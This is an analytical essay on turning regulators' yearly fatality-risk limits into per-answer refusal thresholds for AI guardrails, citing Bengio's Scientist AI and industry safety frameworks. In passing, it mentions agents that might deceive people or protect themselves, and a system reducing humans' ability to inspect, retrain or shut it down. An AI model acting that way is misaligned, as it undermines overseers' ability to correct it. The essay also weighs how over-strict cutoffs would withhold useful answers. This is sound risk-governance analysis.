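# Converting yearly limits on the risk of death into per-answer refusal cutoffs for AI

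## Yearly limits on the risk of death, and AI systems that withhold answers

Safety regulators often limit the danger of an activity by capping one person's chance of dying from it in a year, commonly at one in a million. Some designers of AI systems propose a cutoff for individual answers. A component of the system estimates the harm that releasing an answer could do, and the system withholds the answer if the estimate reaches the cutoff. The yearly limit covers everything a source of danger does to one person over a year, while the cutoff covers the harm one answer could do to anyone. Converting the limit into a cutoff requires assumptions about how many people the answers could harm, how many answers the system releases in a year, and how unevenly the danger falls on those people.

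### The British framework

The yearly limit applies to *individual fatality risk*, the probability that a given source of danger kills a given person within one year. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator of workplace safety, has built much of its policy on this quantity, starting with nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) then extended the approach to work hazards in general. HSE still publishes that document, and the accompanying web page, updated in July 2024, describes the contents as the approach its inspectors use to evaluate risks.

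The framework has three regions, which HSE draws as a triangle with the greatest risks at the top. Risks in the top region are *unacceptable*, and HSE rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless it can be changed to reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to allow it. The middle region contains *tolerable* risks, which people put up with for a benefit such as employment or electricity. Whoever creates a tolerable risk must assess it properly, review it from time to time, and keep it as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The bottom region contains *broadly acceptable* risks, which most people regard as trivial in daily life and for which HSE does not usually demand further action.

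HSE set numerical boundaries for the yearly risk of death. For both workers and the public, a risk of one in a million separates the broadly acceptable region from the tolerable one. The boundary between tolerable and unacceptable is one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for people outside the industry, who bear the risk because society as a whole benefits from the activity.

HSE gave its reasons for the two upper limits in the nuclear document. It observed that about one in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, faced a higher risk. It set the limit for the public ten times lower, which happened to match the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. These limits seldom decide a case. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about one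 in 21,000 in British construction and one in 13,000 in farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (sea fishing excluded), both far below the limit for workers. Hazards that approach the limits also tend to cause public alarm, which HSE acknowledged often matters more than the level of risk.

Unlike the upper limits, one in a million is a guideline for sorting risks, and an activity may exceed it. If a plant exposes its neighbours to a yearly risk of death of one in 50,000, twenty times the guideline, the risk is still in the tolerable region, and the operator may carry on if it has taken every reasonably practicable precaution. Regulators may also need to enforce safety rules when the average risk is below one in a million. Between 1994 and 1999, the risk of death from gas, averaged over the whole population of Great Britain, was about one in 1.5 million a year. HSE still enforced the rules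 firmly because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. It described its numerical criteria as "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense".

HSE comes closest to using one in a million a year as a yes-or-no rule when it advises planning authorities on new housing near major chemical plants. It calculates the risk to a "hypothetical person", a resident with a stated pattern of exposure. It advises against the development if that risk is above ten in a million a year and raises no safety objection if it is below one in a million. Between those levels, it considers the size of the development, the number of people, how vulnerable they are and how long they would be exposed, so even here a risk above one in a million leads to closer scrutiny rather than an automatic objection.

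The regulator defended the figure by comparing it with the risks that people already run. It put the background risk of death from all causes at about one in a hundred a year, averaged over a lifetime, so an extra one in a million raises that risk by one part in ten thousand. The background risk varies widely with age. According to the nuclear document, a British man of 20 had roughly a one in 1,100 chance of dying within the year, and a man of 60 had a one in 65 chance. The extra risk adds about 0.1% to the younger man's existing risk and much less to the older man's. HSE judged that a risk of this size "does not worry us or cause us to alter our ordinary behaviour", provided that the activity brings some benefit and somebody is taking proper precautions.

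HSE also explained why it uses numbers differently at the two ends of the scale. The upper limits rest on equity, the idea that every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In the tolerable and broadly acceptable regions, HSE relies mainly on comparing costs with benefits. A regulator who treated one in a million as an absolute limit would therefore be moving that figure from cost-benefit reasoning to equity reasoning.

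### The origin of "one in a million"

The one-in-a-million figure is older than the British framework and has a separate history in the United States, which begins with cancer-causing substances in food. Mantel and Bryan (1961) proposed a level of "virtual safety" for such substances and set it at a risk of one in 100 million, without deriving it. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, reports that Mantel, when asked how he had chosen the number, replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat." The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted one in 100 million in a 1973 notice about residues of cancer-causing drugs given to farm animals. By its final rule in 1977, the agency had raised the permitted risk to one in a million, which it described as the maximum lifetime risk that is "essentially zero". The figure later spread to other uses, including the clean-up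 of hazardous waste sites. Kelly asked the agencies that relied on it where it came from, and none could produce documentation.

Kelly's report is the only source for the remark about the hat, but the 1961 paper shows that its level was stipulated. It is less clear how far this weakens the case for the British figure. HSE justified its number by comparing it with everyday risks, and that justification does not depend on what the FDA did in 1977. But the number is still a judgement, and the comparison would not rule out one in two million, or one in 500,000.

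The two figures also measure different risks. The FDA's was the risk of getting cancer over a lifetime, while the British one is the risk of dying in a single year. A person who bears a one-in-a-million risk every year for seventy years has a total risk of about 70 in a million, so the American version is some seventy times stricter, and stricter still because not every cancer kills. Anyone who applies "one in a million" to an AI system therefore has to specify which version they mean. Here it is the British one. The *yearly target*, or *T*, is the individual fatality risk that a criterion allows; on HSE's figure, *T* is one in a million per person per year.

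### Scientist AI and its guardrail

The proposal for withholding answers comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his collaborators. Most leading AI companies are trying to build agents, which are systems that plan and act to reach goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a very capable agent could come to deceive people or protect itself against them, and that much of what people want from AI does not require an agent. They propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part of it would generate theories that account for the observed data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. For example, if asked whether a new compound damages the liver, the system would estimate the probability that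 it does. It would have no goals of its own and no memory from one question to the next.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of the Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that answers questions. Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves given some starting assumptions and a fixed body of data. Two features are meant to keep goals out of the Predictor. First, the training data record most text as something that somebody claimed, so the Predictor treats a threat or a sales pitch as evidence to explain rather than a style to imitate. Second, training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people see it. Scientist AI remains a research proposal. The paper lists requirements for the step that labels the data but gives no finished algorithm,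 and it supports several of its premises with informal arguments.

A predictor without goals can still give a dangerous answer, for example by correctly explaining how to make a poison. The design therefore includes a *guardrail*, a component that estimates the harm an output would do and blocks the output if the estimate is above a threshold. In the 2025 version, Scientist AI could be the guardrail for another AI system or for a second copy of itself. It would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that the proposed output violates at least one of them, and reject the output if that probability was too high. Considering several interpretations matters because safety rules are vague, and a guardrail that used only one could miss a danger that is obvious under another.

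The 2026 version spells out the comparison. People first choose a harmful event, something that either happens or does not, and describe it in ordinary language. One of the examples is that the system has reduced humans' ability to inspect it, retrain it or shut it down. The Predictor then estimates the probability of that event twice, once on the supposition that the answer goes out and once on the supposition that it does not. If releasing the answer raises the estimate by the threshold amount or more, the system returns a "no prediction" symbol instead. (Bengio and colleagues measure the rise in log-odds, a rescaled form of probability, and they set a further limit on the system's answers taken together.)

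Using the difference between the two estimates matters because many harmful events have some chance of happening whatever the system does. A guardrail based only on the total risk could refuse harmless questions, such as ones about gardening. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes withholding is the cautious choice, and they say that cases where withholding carries its own risk need a separate analysis. For example, someone who asks how to stop heavy bleeding may come to harm if the system doesn't answer.

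Bengio and colleagues leave the threshold to others. In 2025 they described blocking an action when the probability of harm crosses "a specified threshold" and deciding "based on our risk tolerances". In 2026 they treated the choice of harmful event and the acceptable level of remaining risk as value judgements that designers have to make. Safety regulators' yearly figures are a natural place to look for a number, because they are among the few cases where a public body has written down how much risk of death it regards as small.

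### Probability of harm and expected deaths

The guardrail and the yearly criterion also differ in what they measure. The guardrail in the 2026 paper works with a *probability of harm*, the chance that the chosen event happens. If the event is "somebody dies because of this answer", then one death and ten thousand deaths both count simply as the event having happened. *Expected deaths* take the numbers into account, by multiplying each possible death toll by its probability and adding up the results:

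expected deaths = 1 × P(exactly 1 death) + 2 × P(exactly 2 deaths) + 3 × P(exactly 3 deaths) + …

Two answers can have the same probability of harm but very different expected deaths. Suppose an answer about painkillers has a one in 100,000 chance of leading to the death of the person who asked, and no chance of killing anyone else. Suppose an answer about a virus has the same chance of leading to an outbreak that kills 10,000 people. The expected deaths are 0.00001 for the painkiller answer and 0.1 for the virus answer. A system with a cutoff of one in 10,000 on the probability of harm would release both answers, while one with a cutoff of 0.0001 expected deaths would withhold the virus answer.

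Expected deaths suit a yearly target better than probabilities of harm do, because individual risks add up to the expected number of deaths. If each of a million people runs a one-in-a-million risk of death in a given year, the expected number of deaths among them that year is one, whether they would die separately or all together in one rare disaster. Probabilities of harm do not add up in this way. In the single disaster, the chance that anybody dies is only one in a million. Expected deaths also fit HSE's usage, since the nuclear document defines risk as "the chance and the consequences taken together".

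The quantity to limit for a single answer is the *expected deaths per answer*, or *e*, which is the average number of extra deaths caused by releasing the answer rather than withholding it. The system withholds the answer when *e* is at or above the *per-answer cutoff*. A predictor that only estimates the probabilities of yes-or-no events can still supply *e* in principle. Expected deaths equal the probability of at least one death, plus the probability of at least two, plus the probability of at least three, and so on, and each of these is the probability of a yes-or-no event. The predictor would have to estimate the whole series twice, once with the answer released and once with it withheld, and subtract the second total from the first.

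Expected deaths don't distinguish a small chance of many deaths from a larger chance of one. A third answer, with a one in ten chance of causing a single death, has the same 0.1 expected deaths as the answer about the virus, but many people would find the possible outbreak much worse. HSE addresses this with a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It proposed that, for a single major industrial site, an accident that kills 50 or more people should be treated as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE based this criterion on the risks that ministers had judged just tolerable around the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and warned that it might not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

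## Calculating a per-answer cutoff from a yearly target

Converting a yearly target to a per-answer cutoff starts with a hypothetical table that has a row for each person and a column for each answer the system releases in a year. Each cell holds the extra chance that the answer kills the person. Adding along a row gives the person's yearly risk, and adding down a column gives the answer's expected deaths, *e*.

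Suppose an AI system serves a household of three and answers only two questions in a year, one about painkillers and one about mixing cleaning products. With invented figures, in chances per ten million, the table might look like this:

| | Painkiller answer | Cleaning answer | Person's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who asked | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Her partner | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A lodger who is usually out | 0 | 1 | 1 |
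| Expected deaths from the answer | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The target of one in a million equals ten in ten million, so nobody in the household is over it. The total in the bottom right-hand corner is 10 whether one adds up the people or the answers, and the conversion depends on these two sums being equal.

### From one person's risk to an average per answer

The derivation for any number of people and answers goes as follows.

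1. Each person's yearly risk is the sum, over all the answers released that year, of the chance that the answer kills that person. The target requires this sum to be no more than *T*.
2. If none of the *N* exposed people bears more than *T*, the expected deaths among all of them are no more than *N* × *T*.
3. Adding up the same deaths by answer instead of by person gives the sum of *e* over all *V* released answers.
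4. The sum of *e* is therefore no more than *N* × *T*, and dividing it by the number of answers gives a limit on the average:

average *e* ≤ *N* × *T* / *V*

Step 1 treats each death as the effect of one answer, so it ignores harm that several answers cause together. In Step 2, a total under *N* × *T* is necessary to keep everyone under the target, but it is not sufficient. The household's total could go up to 30 in ten million. If the person who asked bore 25 of that and the others bore nothing, the total would be within the limit, but her own risk would be two and a half times the target. How well the formula protects people like her depends on whom the designers count as exposed.

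In this example, *T* is one in a million, *N* is 8.2 billion (roughly everyone alive), and *V* is one trillion answers a year. The volume is a round number for illustration, not an estimate of any company's traffic.

*N* × *T* = 8,200,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,200 deaths a year

*N* × *T* / *V* = 8,200 / 1,000,000,000,000 = 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per answer

The cutoff comes to one expected death for every 122 million answers. The yearly target looks trivial for one person but allows about 22 deaths a day worldwide. Those deaths are spread over so many answers that each answer's share is tiny.

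The cutoff depends on the population and the yearly number of answers only through their ratio. A trillion answers a year among 8.2 billion people is about 122 per person, and one in a million divided by 122 is again 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. A tenfold error in the population, the target or the number of answers produces a tenfold error in the cutoff.

### Why the average is not yet a cutoff

The cutoff for any single answer can be higher than 8.2 × 10⁻⁹, because that figure limits the average risk of death across all released answers. The two would be equal only if every released answer were right at the cutoff, which is very unlikely. Most questions are about things like recipes, spreadsheets and holiday plans, and their answers carry no measurable risk of death. These harmless answers lower the average, which leaves room for riskier ones.

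The size of that room depends on two features of the released answers. One is the share of them that carry any risk at all, *f*. The other is how close the risky answers come to the cutoff on average, *m*, as a fraction of the cutoff. The average over all answers is then *f* × *m* × cutoff, and setting it equal to the allowed average gives

cutoff = (*N* × *T* / *V*) / (*f* × *m*)

If every answer is risky and sits at the cutoff, *f* and *m* are both 1 and the cutoff equals the average. If only one answer in 10,000 carries any risk, and all of those sit at the cutoff, there are 100 million risky answers a year. Dividing the 8,200 deaths among them raises the cutoff to 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, or one expected death per 12,200 such answers.

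It is more realistic to let the risky answers differ. A simple way to do so is to spread them evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts the same number of answers into each tenfold band. There are then as many answers with a risk between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹¹ as between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. When values are spread this way from a lowest value *a* up to a cutoff *c*, their average is (*c* − *a*) / ln(*c* / *a*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The average has to come to 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, as before. If the lowest risk is 10⁻¹², it is too small to affect the top of the fraction, so the equation becomes

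*c* = 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ × ln(*c* / 10⁻¹²)

The cutoff appears on both sides of the equation, but repeated substitution solves it. A first guess of 10⁻³ on the right gives 1.70 × 10⁻³ on the left. Substituting that value gives 1.74 × 10⁻³, and further rounds barely change it. A system with this cutoff would release an answer that had a one in 600 chance of killing someone.

The table adds the case in which every answer carries some risk and all the risks are spread on the logarithmic scale. All four rows use the same target, population and volume.

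| Risk among released answers | *f* | *m* | Cutoff | One expected death per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer at the cutoff | 1 | 1 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 122 million answers |
| Every answer risky, spread from 10⁻¹² | 1 | 0.087 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 11 million answers |
| One in 10,000 risky, all at the cutoff | 0.0001 | 1 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 12,200 answers |
| One in 10,000 risky, spread from 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | 0.047 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 570 answers |

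The highest cutoff is about 200,000 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how risk is distributed across questions. This is the main practical difficulty with the conversion, because a regulator can choose the target and a company can count its answers, but neither can look up the distribution.

The cutoff depends far more on the share of risky answers than on the lowest risk. Moving the lowest risk from 10⁻¹² down to 10⁻¹⁵ raises the highest cutoff only from 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 2.3 × 10⁻³. If one answer in 1,000 is risky instead of one in 10,000, the cutoff falls about elevenfold, to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. On the logarithmic spread, the tenfold band of risk just below the cutoff holds about 11% of the risky answers and causes 90% of the expected deaths. That band contains about 11 million answers out of a trillion, so an estimate of the yearly total depends mostly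 on about one answer in 90,000.

A designer who uses the average itself as the cutoff will meet the limit on total deaths whatever the distribution, provided that volume is no higher than expected, because no released answer can exceed the average. But the system will be very strict. If the risky answers are spread as in the last row of the table, a cutoff of 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ withholds 58 million of the 100 million risky answers, and the rest cause about 0.04 expected deaths a year, compared with the 8,200 that the target allows.

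The cutoff of 1.7 × 10⁻³ depends on the assumed distribution being right. If one answer in 1,000 is risky, with the same spread, expected deaths are 82,000 a year, ten times the limit. If the assumed share of risky answers is right but they all fall just under the cutoff, expected deaths are about 170,000 a year. This could happen because people who want a dangerous answer have a reason to reword the question until the system answers, in which case the cutoff would itself change the distribution used to calculate it.

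The yearly target might also be met without any cutoff. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is risky, that the risks are spread evenly from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³, and that nobody asks for anything riskier. Releasing every answer would then cause about 4,800 expected deaths a year, which is within the limit of 8,200. Many people would still want the system to withhold an answer with a one in 1,000 chance of killing somebody, but they would need a reason other than the yearly total.

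There is no standard method for estimating such a distribution. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art in modelling AI risk. They point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways a system fails, whereas general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings. Yearly limits on the risk of death developed in the nuclear industry, so they come from a setting that differs from AI in this respect.

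The distribution may also change. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period, and notes that this risk may change with the data, computing resources, algorithm or deployment conditions. A cutoff that suits a system for hospital pharmacists could therefore be wrong for the same model on a public website. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies build safety margins into their thresholds because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. For a per-answer cutoff, that would mean choosing a value well below the calculated one, and the 200,000-fold range gives some idea of how large the margin might have to be.

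### Attempts, success and harm

The formula so far takes *e* as given. For deliberate misuse, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give a way to build up the harm from its causes. They want to put the safety thresholds of different AI companies on a common scale, and they calculate expected harm per year for each route by which an attacker might use AI:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

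The harm added by an AI system is the expected number of deaths a year with the system minus the expected number without it. AI can increase the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, or the deaths per success. In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 1% succeed and each success kills two people, which is 20 deaths. With AI they make 1,500 attempts and 2% succeed, which is 60 deaths, so the system adds 40 deaths a year.

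This is a yearly total for a whole kind of attack. Converting it to a per-answer figure requires the number of answers that helped, which the formula doesn't include. If the attackers used 100,000 answers during the year, the average is 40 / 100,000, or 4 × 10⁻⁴ expected deaths per answer. That is about five times the cutoff for the case where all risky answers carry the same risk, so a system using that cutoff would withhold an answer of average risk. If risk is instead spread logarithmically, the cutoff is 1.7 × 10⁻³ and the system would release it.

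Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm by a factor for how a company releases its model. Access through a public interface counts as 1, and access for vetted customers counts as less. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can count as more, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. The same idea applies to single answers. The same description of how a software flaw works has a different *e* when it goes to the engineer who maintains the software than when it goes to an anonymous stranger.

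Such calculations depend heavily on judgement. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues take a baseline of about $500 billion in damage a year, from an estimate whose 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, a company would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They describe their attack volumes, success probabilities and release factors as their own illustrative starting values, and treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to test. For biological weapons, where most of the harm would be deaths, they found the evidence too weak to support any number. They also say that the calculation should inform where companies set capability thresholds but should not decide releases by itself, whereas a per-answer cutoff would use expected harm much more directly.

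### Extra deaths compared with what?

Since *e* counts only extra deaths, it depends on what would happen if the system refused. Suppose somebody asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, which is printed on the packet. A few of the people who ask this will go on to take an overdose. If the system refuses to answer, they can read the packet, and about as many will overdose anyway. The total risk to the people who ask is above zero, but *e* is close to zero because refusing would prevent almost no deaths.

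The extra risk has to be measured in absolute terms because the target is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates why: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks does far more damage than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues instead measures the rise in log-odds, which for small probabilities depends almost entirely on the ratio between them. An answer that raises the chance of a death from one in a billion to two in a billion produces almost exactly the same rise in log-odds as one that raises it from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, but it adds a million times less risk. No single log-odds threshold can therefore represent a cutoff in expected deaths, so the guardrail would have to subtract the probability of a death without the answer from the probability with it.

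Policy researchers call the added risk *marginal* and the total risk *absolute*. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, regard marginal risk as a sensible measure in general because it shows how much a model changes things. It is also easier to estimate, since catastrophes are rare and there is little data on their absolute probability. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, also give a practical reason for comparison. They propose that organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system compare the two, because often nobody knows the correct outcomes against which to score either one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a model brings minimal extra risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and available elsewhere.

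Marginal risk makes less sense where there is no baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends it for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than dangers that AI creates, such as a system that escapes human control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes the same view. It first estimates the risk of each scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. It notes that scenarios of lost control have no such baseline. The added risk in those scenarios therefore equals the total risk.

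The harder disagreement is over which baseline to use. A company can compare its model with a world without modern AI, perhaps using the technology of 2023, or with a world that already has its competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they mean. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes much the same choice, between a standard fixed at one point in time and a comparison that is updated over time.

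When each new model is compared with existing ones, it can add a little risk, pass, and become part of the baseline for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. For models with published weights, it calls the practice "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". The blog post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can avoid a large marginal increase and still reach the same total increase by releasing models more often, with a smaller increase each time.

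Companies have nonetheless moved in this direction. Williams and colleagues counted at least six developers whose safety frameworks, as of October 2025, allowed or hinted at comparison with competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company adjust its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, provided, among other conditions, that OpenAI's safeguards stayed stricter than the rival's. That clause may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was under way.

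Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 2026 drops that approach, on the grounds that society's risk depends on all developers together. The company argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

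This argument has some force, and it applies to single answers too, since a refusal achieves little if the same answer is easy to get from another system. But Williams and colleagues show that a company can rely on it only if the people who want to do harm know about the other system, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They find the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. They expect accidents, such as harm from bad health advice, to become more common, because a second careless system reaches people the first did not. They think the argument is least likely to hold for loss of control, where each further system may add its own chance of disaster. They also doubt that any regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

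Substitution between systems also causes a problem for a yearly target, because the conversion needs the values of *e* to add up to the total number of deaths. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* gives an example in which they fall far short. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Whichever gets there first decides the outcome, and it has a 10% chance of having made its system safe. The chance of disaster is about 89%. With only two developers it would be about 86%, so each developer can truthfully claim to add just 2.9 percentage points. Their claims total less than 9 points out of 89. The post had divided the total risk equally among developers. Its author accepted the correction but replied that this simpler sum is more accurate when the risks are smaller.

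When risk is calculated for single answers, substitution can leave every death uncounted, even if each answer's risk is small. Suppose a million people a year want a certain dangerous answer, each answer has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a death, and three AI systems would all give it. Anyone whom one system refuses goes to another, so a refusal by any one system makes no difference, and *e* is zero for each. About a hundred people die, yet by this measure no system has used any of its yearly limit. Comparing with a world without AI systems would count these deaths, but it can also overcount. If everyone asked all three systems, each system's total would include the same hundred deaths, making three hundred in all.

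HSE's practice supports using the fixed baseline. Its yearly figure for a chemical plant is the risk the plant adds to the risks of ordinary life, and a dangerous factory next door does not reduce it. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe instead includes rival systems in both of its estimates, with the answer and without it. To make the yearly target mean what it means for a factory, a designer could have the Predictor assume, in the estimate without the answer, that no comparable AI system had given the answer either. The system would then refuse some questions whose answers people could easily get from a competitor, which would inconvenience users without saving many lives.

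It may be better to keep both figures. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic's new Risk Reports assess overall as well as marginal risk. An operator could similarly base the cutoff on the difference its own refusal makes, and measure the yearly total against the fixed baseline. A large gap between the totals on the two measures would show that much of the danger comes from questions that several systems will answer, and no operator can reduce that danger much alone.

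## Which people count as exposed

The figure of 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ expected deaths per answer came from treating everyone alive as the exposed population, *N*. This choice allows the most deaths, because the allowance grows with the number of people counted. It makes sense for an answer that could help somebody start an epidemic, which could reach anyone. It makes much less sense for a wrong answer about medicine, where nearly all the danger falls on the person who asked. Counting everyone in that case would raise the number of deaths allowed by including billions of people who never use the system and bear almost none of the risk.

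### Four populations

A designer could count only the system's users. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If they share one trillion answers a year equally, each receives about 830. Keeping a user's own yearly risk within one in a million then requires an average risk of no more than 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per answer, about a seventh of the figure for everyone alive.

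Some people use a chatbot far more than others. Someone who works with one all day might receive 20,000 answers a year, or about 55 a day, and the same target then allows a risk of only 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per answer. If all the harm falls on one million people, the target allows one expected death a year among them, which is 10⁻¹² per answer when divided among a trillion answers.

| Whom the limit protects | Average risk allowed per answer | One expected death per | Deaths a year from one trillion answers |
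|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive (8.2 billion) | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 122 million answers | 8,200 |
| The average user (1.2 billion users) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 833 million answers | 1,200 |
| A user who receives 20,000 answers | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 20 billion answers | 50 |
| One million people who bear all the harm | 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion answers | 1 |

These are averages, so the cutoff for a single answer could still be higher if most answers are harmless. But the choice of population can change the average by a factor of 8,200, and a wrong choice can put people in serious danger. Suppose a designer allows 8,200 deaths a year on the assumption that everyone is exposed. If the deaths all fall on the 1.2 billion users, the average user's risk is nearly seven times the target. If they all fall on one million people, each has a one in 122 chance of dying from the system's answers that year, which is close to the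 average background risk of death from all causes.

Errors in the user count matter much less. A weekly figure leaves out people who use the system once a month, so the yearly count must be higher. The count also changes quickly. ChatGPT passed 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 and reached 1.2 billion by late September, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. People also use ChatGPT more often over time, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026) reports that they send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. If every user's messages increased that much, the limit per answer would fall by a third.

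The lowest figure in the table, 10⁻¹², comes from spreading the allowance of a million people over a trillion answers, most of which go to other people. If the million people use the system as much as anyone else, they receive only about 830 million answers, and dividing one death among those gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ again. A system that could recognise these people could therefore limit the risk of their answers alone. If it can't recognise them, and they ask the same questions as everyone else, its estimate for each question is an average over all the people who might be asking. A risk of 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ to one of them then looks like 10⁻¹², because only one user in 1,200 belongs to the group. The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose has no memory from one question to the next, so it would often have to average in this way.

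When one person bears all the risk of an answer, the individual target also limits the cutoff to one in a million. A single answer with a higher risk of death breaks that person's target, however few of the system's answers are risky. The cutoffs derived in the previous section from the share of risky answers therefore meet the target only if the risk of each such answer spreads over at least 82 people for the cutoff of 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, or 1,700 people for 1.7 × 10⁻³. Answers about a virus might meet that condition, unlike answers about painkillers.

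### The hypothetical person

HSE generally deals with uneven exposure by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person, as it does in its advice on housing near chemical plants. Assessing every real person would take too long, and it would be hard to draw general conclusions from thousands of separate results. Using a hypothetical person also lets HSE act before anybody is in danger. Real people can compare their own circumstances with the assumed ones to judge whether their risk is greater or smaller.

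For a nuclear site, HSE uses three hypothetical people outside the fence, each living in a way that would give the highest realistic radiation dose by a different route. One is a child who is always in the nearest house. Another regularly eats as much as is plausible of the local food most affected by the plant's discharges. The third stays at the worst spot throughout an accidental release, in the worst weather. Nobody is likely to match any of these descriptions exactly, but precautions that protect all three should protect the real neighbours. When inspectors apply the precautions, they still have to check whether any real person falls outside these patterns and needs more protection.

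Assessing the most exposed person also prevents a company from meeting a limit merely by spreading the risk over more people. HSE describes an employer who regularly dismisses and replaces workers so that nobody spends long near a hazard, then claims that precautions are unnecessary. An AI company could lower its average risk per user in a similar way without intending to. Suppose its system gains 400 million occasional users who each ask ten questions a year. The number of users rises by a third but the number of answers by only 0.4%, so the allowed average risk per answer rises from 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. At the allowed average, a person who receives 20,000 answers would then bear 32 times the target instead of 24, although their own use has not changed.

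The average British risk of death from gas, about one in 1.5 million a year, can be far lower than the risk some people face. It corresponds to about 38 deaths a year among roughly 57 million people. Suppose, for illustration, that half of those deaths happened among a million tenants whose landlords skipped the safety checks. The tenants' risk would be 19 in a million, far above the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable, while everyone else's would be about one in three million. HSE let concern for such tenants override the average. It took enforcement action against landlords and publicized annual checks, which addressed the cause of the extra danger without restricting everybody's gas supply.

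The comparison suggests that an AI company should find the people at greatest risk before it lowers the cutoff for all users. A very low cutoff would withhold useful medical answers from hundreds of millions of people to protect a small group, whom other measures might protect better. It also matters how extreme the hypothetical person is. HSE acknowledges the objection that protecting every individual can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, which overstates risks and imposes disproportionate costs. An AI designer could always imagine a user so fragile that almost any answer might lead to death, and the cutoff for that user would be close to zero. The nuclear cases avoid this by requiring the highest *realistic* exposure.

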